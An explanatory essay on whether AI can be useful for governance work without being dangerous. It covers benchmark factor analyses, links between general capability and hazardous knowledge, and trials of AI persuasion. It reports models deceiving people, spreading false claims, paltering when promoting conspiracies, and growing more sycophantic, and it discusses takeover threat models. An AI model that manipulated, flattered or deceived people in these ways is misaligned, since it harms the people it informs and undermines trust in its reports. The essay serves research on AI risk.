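Theory does not establish how much of an ability a system needs to be useful, or how much makes it dangerous. Safety researchers disagree about whether there is a workable gap between the two levels. Test scores from thousands of language models provide only indirect evidence on this question.

### The sweet spot and its critics

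In a 2025 essay on using AI to make AI safe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this gap the "sweet spot". He wants AI labour to strengthen society's ability to build more capable AI safely, judge risks, and hold back development when necessary. His examples include all four governance-support tasks. In the sweet spot, the leading AI systems could radically improve those abilities but, given the precautions in place, could not disempower humanity.

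The bottom of this range is a usefulness threshold, and the top is a very high danger threshold. A system could help someone kill thousands of people without being able to disempower humanity, so a model within the range may already be past the levels at which developers worry about misuse.

Carlsmith is not sure whether people will be able to benefit from such a range, or for how long. He notes that better precautions would widen it, and that AI could help build them. He also suggests that different tasks may have different ranges, which would matter a great deal for governance work. For example, an AI might need less capability to help with coordination than to do alignment research.

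Critics reply that a range of ability where AI is useful but not dangerous would be unstable at best and may not exist. Their argument is about AI that solves the alignment problem. An AI that outperformed the best human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy might be able to take over the world with those skills alone. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about AI systems' goals, so it would very probably notice if its own goals differed from its makers'. Even if a safe range existed, it would be narrow, and companies racing each other would not stop there.

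The point about skill applies least to governance. An AI mediator only as skilled as an ordinary diplomat could already help, especially if it worked faster. Alignment may depend on a breakthrough that no one has made yet, but a treaty rarely does.

The point about self-knowledge applies to some tasks. A monitoring system that compares power readings with declared training runs does not need to consider AI systems' goals. A strategic forecasting system might need to if a government asks it whether a rival's AI project will escape its developers' control, because it would have to predict how systems similar to itself would behave.

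Racing is a problem for everyone, but a governance tool doesn't have to run on the newest model. A mediator that is good enough this year will probably still be good enough next year, and its owners can keep using it after more dangerous models appear. It is harder to keep using an old model for monitoring, because inspectors have to keep up with cheats who may be using the latest systems.

Defenders of the sweet spot add that an AI can be useful before it can do a whole job alone. They hope to get useful work from closely supervised systems, even ones that know their goals differ from ours. That hope seems more plausible for an AI forecaster whose answers people can check against events than for an AI mediator holding five states' secrets.

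### Danger as strategic skill

Both sides often write as if capability were a single quantity. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay about the point at which people would lose control to AI agents, argues that the danger comes from strategic skill in particular. The skill has at least three parts:

- predicting the world accurately, especially individual people and groups
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition-building
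- planning and gathering resources over years, and changing the plan as events unfold.

The essay's author doesn't expect AI agents to pose an existential risk until they are about as good as people at this kind of action. An AI could reach that point while still being very bad at other things. For example, if it couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube by hand, it could pay or persuade someone to do it.

This is a problem for governance work. A general measure of capability would give a good mediator and a good programmer the same score, but the mediator's skills are much closer to the essay's list. Strategic forecasting draws on the first part of that list, and negotiation draws on the first two. Checking electricity records against declarations draws on little of it unless someone is trying to cheat.

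However, none of the four tasks requires a system to gather resources for itself over years. The essay also treats strategic ability as dependent on circumstances, so an agent cut off from the world has none, no matter how clever it is. On this view, limiting the actions available to a system directly reduces the danger.

The danger threshold also depends on the people the AI would have to outmanoeuvre. One reader commenting on the essay pointed out that people with their own AI advisers would be harder to beat. If each of the five states in the treaty talks had an adviser that could spot manipulation, a manipulative mediator would need more skill to succeed. Widespread use of governance tools might therefore raise the threshold that critics fear these tools will cross.

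To test this view with statistics, researchers would need to know whether strategic skill rises with the abilities that make a model useful for other work. Most available studies measure those abilities but not strategic skill.

### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They measure this with a correlation, which is 1 when two scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls perfectly as the other rises. They use factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests.

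In the simplest version there is one general ability, *g*. If all scores are on a common scale, then

*score on test j = λⱼ × g + everything peculiar to that test*.

The loading *λⱼ* is the correlation between test *j* and the general ability, *g*. Suppose tests of arithmetic, reading and logic have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the tests have only *g* in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so arithmetic and reading correlate at 0.72, arithmetic and logic at 0.63, and reading and logic at 0.56. The share of each test's variance that *g* explains is the square of its loading. The three squares average about 0.65, so *g* explains about 65% of the variance across the tests.

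Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations. Many use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. It doesn't separate out the variation specific to each test, so its components can include some of it.

To apply these methods to AI, researchers treat each language model as a person who has taken a set of tests. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities. A strong general factor therefore shows that the models' abilities are correlated, not that the models are clever. A class of weak pupils can show as strong a general factor as a class of brilliant ones, so the size of the factor doesn't show whether the models have reached a threshold for usefulness or danger.

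### One ability or several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. The paper interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of ordinary text. Comprehension and reasoning were moderately correlated (0.51), but the correlation between reasoning and text prediction was only 0.22, which could easily have arisen by chance.

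Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse, which suggests that post-training can push abilities in opposite directions. But 29 models is a small sample for this method, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. A second method that works better with small samples did find much the same factors.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a larger sample of models and found a dominant general factor. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository, but many were near-copies of each other, so they based their main results on 591. The average correlation among their 12 tests was 0.73, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance.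 Abilities seem to be more tightly linked in language models than in people, although Ilić and Gignac note that their tests covered a narrower range than a full set of human intelligence tests and included nothing spatial.

The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities, and cites these two studies' conflicting results as an example of what happens without one. Both studies test arithmetic, history, law, summarizing and similar subjects, but neither tests whether a model can broker a deal or change someone's mind, which are abilities relevant to governance work.

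The way researchers scale the scores also matters. Kearns (2026), in his Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from one difficult benchmark, ranging from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. In his simplest analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance and a second explained 16%. He then rescaled the scores to account for guessing and for gains shrinking near full marks. Two factors of similar size, explaining 41% and 37%, replaced the dominant one. A third, explaining 14%, resembled the second factor from the simpler analysis.

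Kearns also built a statistical model that accounts for the size of the language models, and he argues that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. His results support this only in part, because almost the same two factors replaced it when he rescaled the scores and left size out. Some of the apparent unity of language models' abilities may therefore come from how the scores are scaled.

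Kearns also tested another use of general factors, the observational scaling laws that Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024. These reduce a model's benchmark scores to a few principal components and use them to predict how it will do on a new task. Kearns held out each of his 19 tasks in turn, fitted the method to the weakest 80% of scores on that task, and tried to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 0.91 on the weaker models and 1.47 on the stronger ones. His own method had a smaller error on the stronger models, 1.16, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Predictions from model size alone had a much larger error, 3.56.

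A safety researcher would like to predict a dangerous ability in the same way, from a new model's ordinary scores. These results suggest that such predictions are better than nothing but less accurate for the strongest models, which matter most. On one task, the average squared error for the strongest models was above 10.

### The Epoch index and what it leaves out

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has built a scale for the general factor, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that have been tested on several. A model gets a higher index value for doing better on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which converts an index value into an expected score on that benchmark.

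The index works because models that rank high on one benchmark usually rank high on the others. Epoch AI compared the rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding. So a model's coding score is nearly as good a guide to its score on a mathematics test as its score on another mathematics test.

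Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in benchmark scores after the general factor, which was the largest component and captured about half of the variance. A second component was much smaller and only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored highly on the second component were good at using computers to carry out tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's language model Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

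*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, describes the method behind the index. According to a blogger's notes on the paper, the index's errors in predicting particular scores also follow patterns. If the errors were purely random, all models with the same index value would have the same strengths, and price would be a government's only reason to choose one over another.

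It makes more sense to measure the sweet spot in months than in points on a capability index. Suppose a model becomes a useful mediator at 140 points and a dangerous manipulator at 150, and the best models gain ten points a year. The sweet spot between the two would then last a year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Another reasonable index might make the gap look twice as wide, but the dates on which models crossed the two thresholds would be the same.

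A single index can also hide large weaknesses. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, including a search for tokens hidden in boxes. On the hard version of that search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only a picture of the boxes and 0.99 when it also had a description in words, though the description added no new information. People did about equally well with words and with pictures.

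A weakness of this kind could matter for compliance monitoring. A model might be excellent at reading a data centre's logs but unreliable with satellite images of the same building, and its index value would not show the difference.

### Dangerous knowledge and general ability

The studies so far mostly compare harmless abilities with each other. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the question by including tests of hazardous knowledge. The researchers tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure safety really measure general capability. They studied 27 base models, which had only their initial training on text, and 26 chat models. The main component of the scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks explained 78% of the variance in the base models and 71% in the chat models. They used this component to give each model a capability score, then correlated that score with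 the model's results on various safety tests.

One of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm. Among chat models, the correlation between general capability and hazardous knowledge was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper reports these as negative numbers because it scores all its tests so that higher means safer.) For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, which are designed to measure much the same thing.

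This is the best support in these studies for the bundling claim, that training a useful ability can also produce a dangerous one. The models' knowledge of weapons could grow without anyone setting out to teach it. But the evidence concerns knowledge, and carrying out an attack takes more than knowing how it works. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and some were very small.

A forecaster should be well calibrated, meaning events it gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between chat models' accuracy on a broad knowledge test and a standard measure of their calibration. Chat models were also worse calibrated than base models. A government therefore can't assume that a more knowledgeable model will give more trustworthy probabilities.

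More capable chat models were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to want (correlation 0.67). This is a problem for risk communication, because an adviser that tells legislators what they already believe is of little use. In these data, dangerous knowledge rose with general ability more reliably than some of the qualities that governance work needs did.

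### What a correlation of 0.8 allows

Suppose a useful ability, such as mediation, and a dangerous one, such as hacking, have a correlation of 0.8 across models, slightly lower than the correlations Ren and colleagues found between capability and hazardous knowledge. The share of variance the two abilities have in common is the square of their correlation, 0.8² = 0.64, or 64%. The other 36% of the variation in hacking has no linear relationship with mediation.

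If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of a bell curve, then among models that are above average at mediation, the share that are below average at hacking is

½ − arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 0.205,

or about one in five. A customer who wanted a good mediator that was a poor hacker would have some to choose from, provided that someone had tested all the candidates for hacking.

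However, a model can be above average at hacking without being dangerous, and the thresholds for useful mediation and dangerous hacking could lie anywhere on the two scales. If each ability is measured in standard deviations above the average model, models that score *u* on mediation will score 0.8*u* on hacking on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The table uses invented thresholds to show the chance that a model just good enough at mediation is past the danger threshold for hacking.

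| Usefulness threshold for mediation | Danger threshold for hacking | Chance that the mediator is a dangerous hacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% |

The correlation is 0.8 in every row, yet the chance ranges from negligible to very high. Even a perfect correlation would leave a sweet spot in the first case, because a model that scored 1 on mediation would also score 1 on hacking, well below 2. A high correlation makes it harder to find a model that is strong in one ability and weak in the other, but it doesn't show that models become dangerous before they become useful. Finding that out requires measuring how good a model must be at mediation to be useful and at hacking to be dangerous.

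### Why a correlation can't show what a task needs

One of Ilić and Gignac's tests combined questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy, and another combined medical genetics, clinical knowledge and similar subjects. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.98 across 591 models, but nobody needs to understand genetics to answer a question about the law of the sea. The same models did well on both tests because their developers had trained them on a lot of text about both sets of subjects.

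Model size has a similar effect. Suppose size has a correlation of 0.9 with skill at mediation and 0.9 with skill at hacking, and nothing else connects the two. The two skills will still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. This is as high as the figure in the worked example, even though skill at mediation would not predict skill at hacking among models of the same size.

Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used to train base models had a correlation of about 0.97 with their general capability. Training compute also predicted chat models' hazardous knowledge about as well as their capability scores did. Statistical analysis can therefore barely distinguish the effect of general capability from the effect of training compute.

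Differences in release date can also inflate the correlations. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will tend to correlate, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. One of Epoch's measures runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The newer model would beat the older one at mediation, hacking and nearly everything else, so including both raises the correlation without showing how these skills are related.

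When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average correlation among his 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. The remaining correlation might reflect a real common ability, or it might reflect better training data or newer methods, which can improve many scores without making a model larger.

How reassuring this is depends on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on apparently unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve models by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

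The difference is crucial for governance tools, because governments in a contingent world could commission a mediator without hacking skills, whereas in a deep world they would get those skills anyway. Epoch AI treats Claude's unusual profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend large sums on specialised training data, which may be stronger evidence, as this spending would be harder to explain if every skill improved without such data. But skills could still spill over into one another a good deal, and mediation and manipulation are surely more closely related than coding and mathematics.

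More benchmark scores of the same kind won't settle the question, because nearly all of the models come from developers who were trying to improve many abilities at once. A more informative experiment would train a single model further on negotiation alone and test its persuasion and hacking before and after, so that size, date and initial training data were the same in both tests. Experiments that remove an ability allow the same kind of before-and-after comparison, and experiments on how persuasion changes with model size at least measure one of the strategic skills directly.

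## Experiments on persuasion and risk communication

Persuasion is the dangerous capability closest to explaining a risk. An AI that briefs legislators for an agency and one that misleads them for a lobbyist are both used to change what legislators believe. Randomised trials can show how much the two tasks have in common, because an experimenter can change only the model, its training, its instructions or the truth of the claim and keep the conversation otherwise the same.

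In most of the trials, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI that argues for it, and rate it again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such discussion. An effect of 10 points means the conversation moved the average person from, say, 50 to 60.

### Where persuasive skill comes from

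*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of this kind. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, post-training and prompts, and whether the model had any information about the person.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding 1.59 points. At that rate, doubling a 6-point effect through size alone would take nearly 6,000 times the compute. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an earlier trial of single written messages, compared 24 models on 25,982 Americans and also found diminishing returns to size.

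Post-training made a bigger difference than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, are thought to be the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.19 points. Among models that developers had post-trained differently, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive through training. Teaching a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect (0.26 points, which could easily be chance). A better method was to have the model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and send the one that a second model, called a reward model, predicted would shift the person's opinion most. This added 2.32 points for open-source models. Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a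 laptop, went from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. Their result supports this only in part, because the small model generated the replies but a much larger reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, selected which ones to use. Imitation, the method that changed only the small model, barely helped. To build a persuasive system without relying on a large model, someone with little computing power would also need a small reward model that was nearly as good, which these trials did not test.

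The most persuasive of the eight prompts told the model to present many facts and a lot of evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction.

Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, even when the model knew the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. This is surprising if manipulation depends on detailed models of people, as the theoretical argument holds. These systems changed minds mostly by supplying arguments. But a system that had worked with a legislator for a year would know far more about them than it could learn from a questionnaire, so the theory could still be right about advisers that people use for a long time.

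### More claims, fewer of them true

The persuasive models and prompts all produced more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the trials' conditions.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers used an AI with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But for the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was only 62% when the model was prompted to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

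The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points. Figures marked with an asterisk are too small to distinguish from chance.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open-source models) | +0.26* | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
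| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence | −0.73* | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that falsehoods were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, since inventing evidence did not make the model more convincing. Models that make many claims quickly seem to run out of good ones.

The first row is the most encouraging for risk communication. Imitation made the models more accurate without making them noticeably more persuasive, so an agency can train a model to explain risks more accurately without also training it to be more persuasive.

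### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who could earn bonuses of up to £1,000 if they were among the best performers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

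| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The coaching made no significant difference to their results. None of the 275 people in the first two studies was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

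The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A further experiment measured real donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, although in this experiment they typed instead of talking to people on the doorstep.

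Most of this influence had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Voters seem to be harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for one of the two main candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to the American Enterprise Institute, about six minutes with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political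 advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. The Spokesman-Review reported that about one in ten voters there switched to supporting the AI's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

If a campaign held such conversations with a tenth of American voters and one in 25 of them switched, that would be 0.4% of the electorate, enough to decide a very close election if the effect lasted until polling day. But the study paid its participants, and most voters would probably not spend six minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

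### True claims and false ones

These effects do not show whether an AI is informing people or manipulating them, because both can change a person's mind. A better test is whether the same method works as well for false claims as for true ones. Let *T* be the average shift towards a true claim and *F* the average shift towards a false one. If *F/T* is close to 0, the method works only when the evidence is good, so the people it convinces have probably learned something. If *F/T* is close to 1, the method's success in convincing people is not evidence that the claim is true.

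The first well-known trials measured only *T*. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many readers took this as a sign that facts can still change minds.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies false. The table shows how much belief changed towards the side the AI argued for. The models in every row except the third were allowed to lie.

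| Model | Arguing for the theory (*F*) | Arguing against it (*T*) | *F/T* | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 1.12 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 0.92 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 1.36 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 0.64 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 1.13 | 82.1% |

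Most of the ratios are close to 1, so the truth gave the AI little or no average advantage when it was free to lie. In the first study, participants also rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them, and their trust in AI rose more.

Large changes in belief were more common towards the truth than away from it, a difference the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of people whose AI argued against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those whose AI argued for it. People were also more cautious in public than in private. Conversations that promoted a theory made them at most slightly more willing to share posts supporting it, while conversations that debunked one made them much less willing. Legislators may be similarly cautious about claims they have to defend in debate.

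*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each and were paid for correct ones. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to succeed, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed it less, to 78.0% and 62.4%.

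Claude's deception therefore had a larger effect than its honesty, 15.1 points compared with 12.2. But people working alone already got 70.2% of answers right, so honest persuasion could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while deception could lower it by as much as 70.2. Honest persuasion achieved 41% of the possible improvement, and deceptive persuasion did 22% of the possible damage. By this measure, honest persuasion had a clear advantage, probably because many participants already knew something about the answers. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing people whose average belief was near the middle of the scale.

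Quiz takers also became suspicious of Claude. Its lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people stopped following its wrong advice. After confidently rejecting one of its false arguments, they agreed with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%.

Legislators hearing about a new AI risk may not know enough to protect themselves in this way. In the 2026 persuasion trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had lied. If an agency cannot rely on its audience to notice errors, it has to make the system accurate before the briefing.

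### Telling a model to be accurate

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, but its ability to argue against them hardly changed (third row of the conspiracy table).

Part of the fall came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model declined to argue for the conspiracy and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. These conversations reduced belief by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the conspiracy, it still had 64% of its previous effect, which it achieved by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice called paltering. David Rand, who worked on both the conspiracy and the voter experiments, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

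Paltering is a serious problem for risk communication, since every summary leaves things out. A two-page summary of a two-hundred-page assessment could mention only the alarming findings, or only the reassuring ones, without containing a false sentence. A line-by-line fact-check would find no errors, so someone has to compare the overall impression the summary gives with the full assessment.

Instructing models to be accurate may also work unevenly. Nature Asia (2025) reported that in all three countries in the election experiments, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents. A commentary published with the experiments noted that this happened even when the models were instructed to be truthful.

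When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy and allowed it to invent evidence, it usually argued against the conspiracy, even without being told to be accurate. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 14 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. The other three leading models mostly promoted the conspiracy as asked. Developers can therefore build a very capable model that resists this use, but most had not done so.

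The instruction and GPT-5.2's training changed the models' propensity to mislead, but did not show that the models lacked the ability. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives further evidence that propensity matters a great deal. It compared models that discussed a political topic naturally with models told to argue for a side. Telling models to argue for a side made people 10.6 percentage points more likely to take the model's side. An agency that wants a model to explain a topic can omit that instruction, but a lobbyist can include it.

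Some evidence also suggests that people can recover from a misleading conversation. After the first conspiracy experiment, researchers told participants whose AI had promoted a theory that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended lower than it had started. However, the correction came immediately, and from researchers who knew which claims were false. A legislature would need an independent adviser to identify and correct false claims.

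### Trials on climate, health and AI risk

Trials that come closer to real risk communication have had mixed results. In *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, 949 climate sceptics and then another 333 people talked to ChatGPT. The conversations made them slightly more willing to act, but the effects on their scepticism were small, inconsistent and short-lived. Extending the conversation from three rounds to six did not help.

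*Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* took a more tailored approach, in which participants described their main reservation about climate change and the AI tried to answer it. A later paper, *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026), reports that in earlier studies, conversations with ChatGPT reduced specific reservations and general scepticism about climate change. Its own trial involved 1,201 people who were already concerned about the climate. Talking to a personalised AI corrected some of their mistakes about which actions help most and made them more willing to take those actions. This trial is closer to what a briefing should do, because participants had asked to learn something and the researchers tested what they knew.

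*Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science* (Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, 2025) tested an AI that reworded headlines about climate research to fit sceptics' existing views. In an experiment with 2,000 people, sceptics engaged more with the articles, and the researchers report that the headlines remained factually sound. The line between presentation and manipulation is less clear here, because good press officers and propagandists both do much the same thing.

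Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karinshak and colleagues in which people rated vaccine messages written by GPT-3 as more effective than those of a public health authority. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so writing a good health message may not take much capability. However, people's ratings of a message are a poor guide to what they learn from it.

No published trial appears to have tested whether an AI can explain AI risk. The nearest evidence is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a human speaker's talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability that unimpeded development of advanced AI would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds least. People who attend such a talk are hardly typical, and the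 survey does not show whether they became better informed, since nobody knows the true probability.

There also seem to be no published trials of AI briefings for legislators or other officials. The political studies reviewed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) concern policy arguments, campaign messages and replies to hostile users on social media. Officials might be harder to mislead than survey participants because they have staff, expertise and a professional suspicion of lobbyists, but they are also short of time and have to vote on many things they know little about.

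A trial with officials should measure how close their beliefs are to the assessment they were briefed on, including their beliefs about how uncertain it is. The usual measure, how much their beliefs changed, can favor the worse explainer. Suppose an agency's assessment puts the chance of a serious accident at 10%, and legislators start by believing it is 2%. If one system moves them to 10% and another moves them to 40%, the first has an effect of 8 points and the second 38, so the worse explainer scores almost five times higher.

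### How much persuasion a briefing needs

Strong evidence now supports the claim that risk communication uses the same *kind* of ability as manipulation. In the conspiracy experiments, the same models used the same sort of conversation to move people towards the truth and away from it, and a reader could not tell from the technique which conversations were honest.

A useful explainer may not need a dangerous level of persuasive ability. To explain a 10% risk, a model has to read the assessment correctly and answer questions clearly, and it needs to change listeners' minds only as far as the evidence justifies. Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that conversational AI increases people's political knowledge about as effectively as their own internet searches. If search is the alternative, an AI explainer can be useful without superhuman persuasion, and its usefulness may depend more on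 accuracy and on saving a busy legislator's time.

The danger threshold is harder to place. The best models are already more persuasive in writing than every group of experts they have been tested against, but most of their effect on a stranger's opinions fades within months. Manipulating an electorate would mean reaching millions of people, probably more than once. A committee may have only twenty members, and its briefing system would talk to them every week. A model could do serious damage there with far less persuasive power, so one that is fairly safe as a public chatbot may not be safe as a legislature's only adviser.

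Agencies can reduce this danger without changing the model. When the researchers held the AI to human speed, it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models without the limit, so an agency could restrict how much its system writes. It could also publish a fixed summary and leave questions to human staff. In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. However, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that a chatbot reduced overall polarisation about as well as a static text, and *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which conversations did no better than a single basic argument. Limiting the volume of claims therefore looks like a more dependable safeguard than avoiding conversation, although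 legislators with many questions would get shorter answers.

The evidence on *bundling* is more favourable to governance work than the correlations between benchmark scores suggested. Persuasiveness rises only slowly with model size, and models of the same size can differ by several points because of their post-training. A developer could probably build a very capable analyst without also making it as persuasive as possible. But developers have imperfect control over persuasiveness. GPT-4o became much more persuasive between August 2024 and March 2025, and nothing in the trials shows that OpenAI was aiming for that. Developers would have to test for persuasion after every round of post-training to know how persuasive a model had become.

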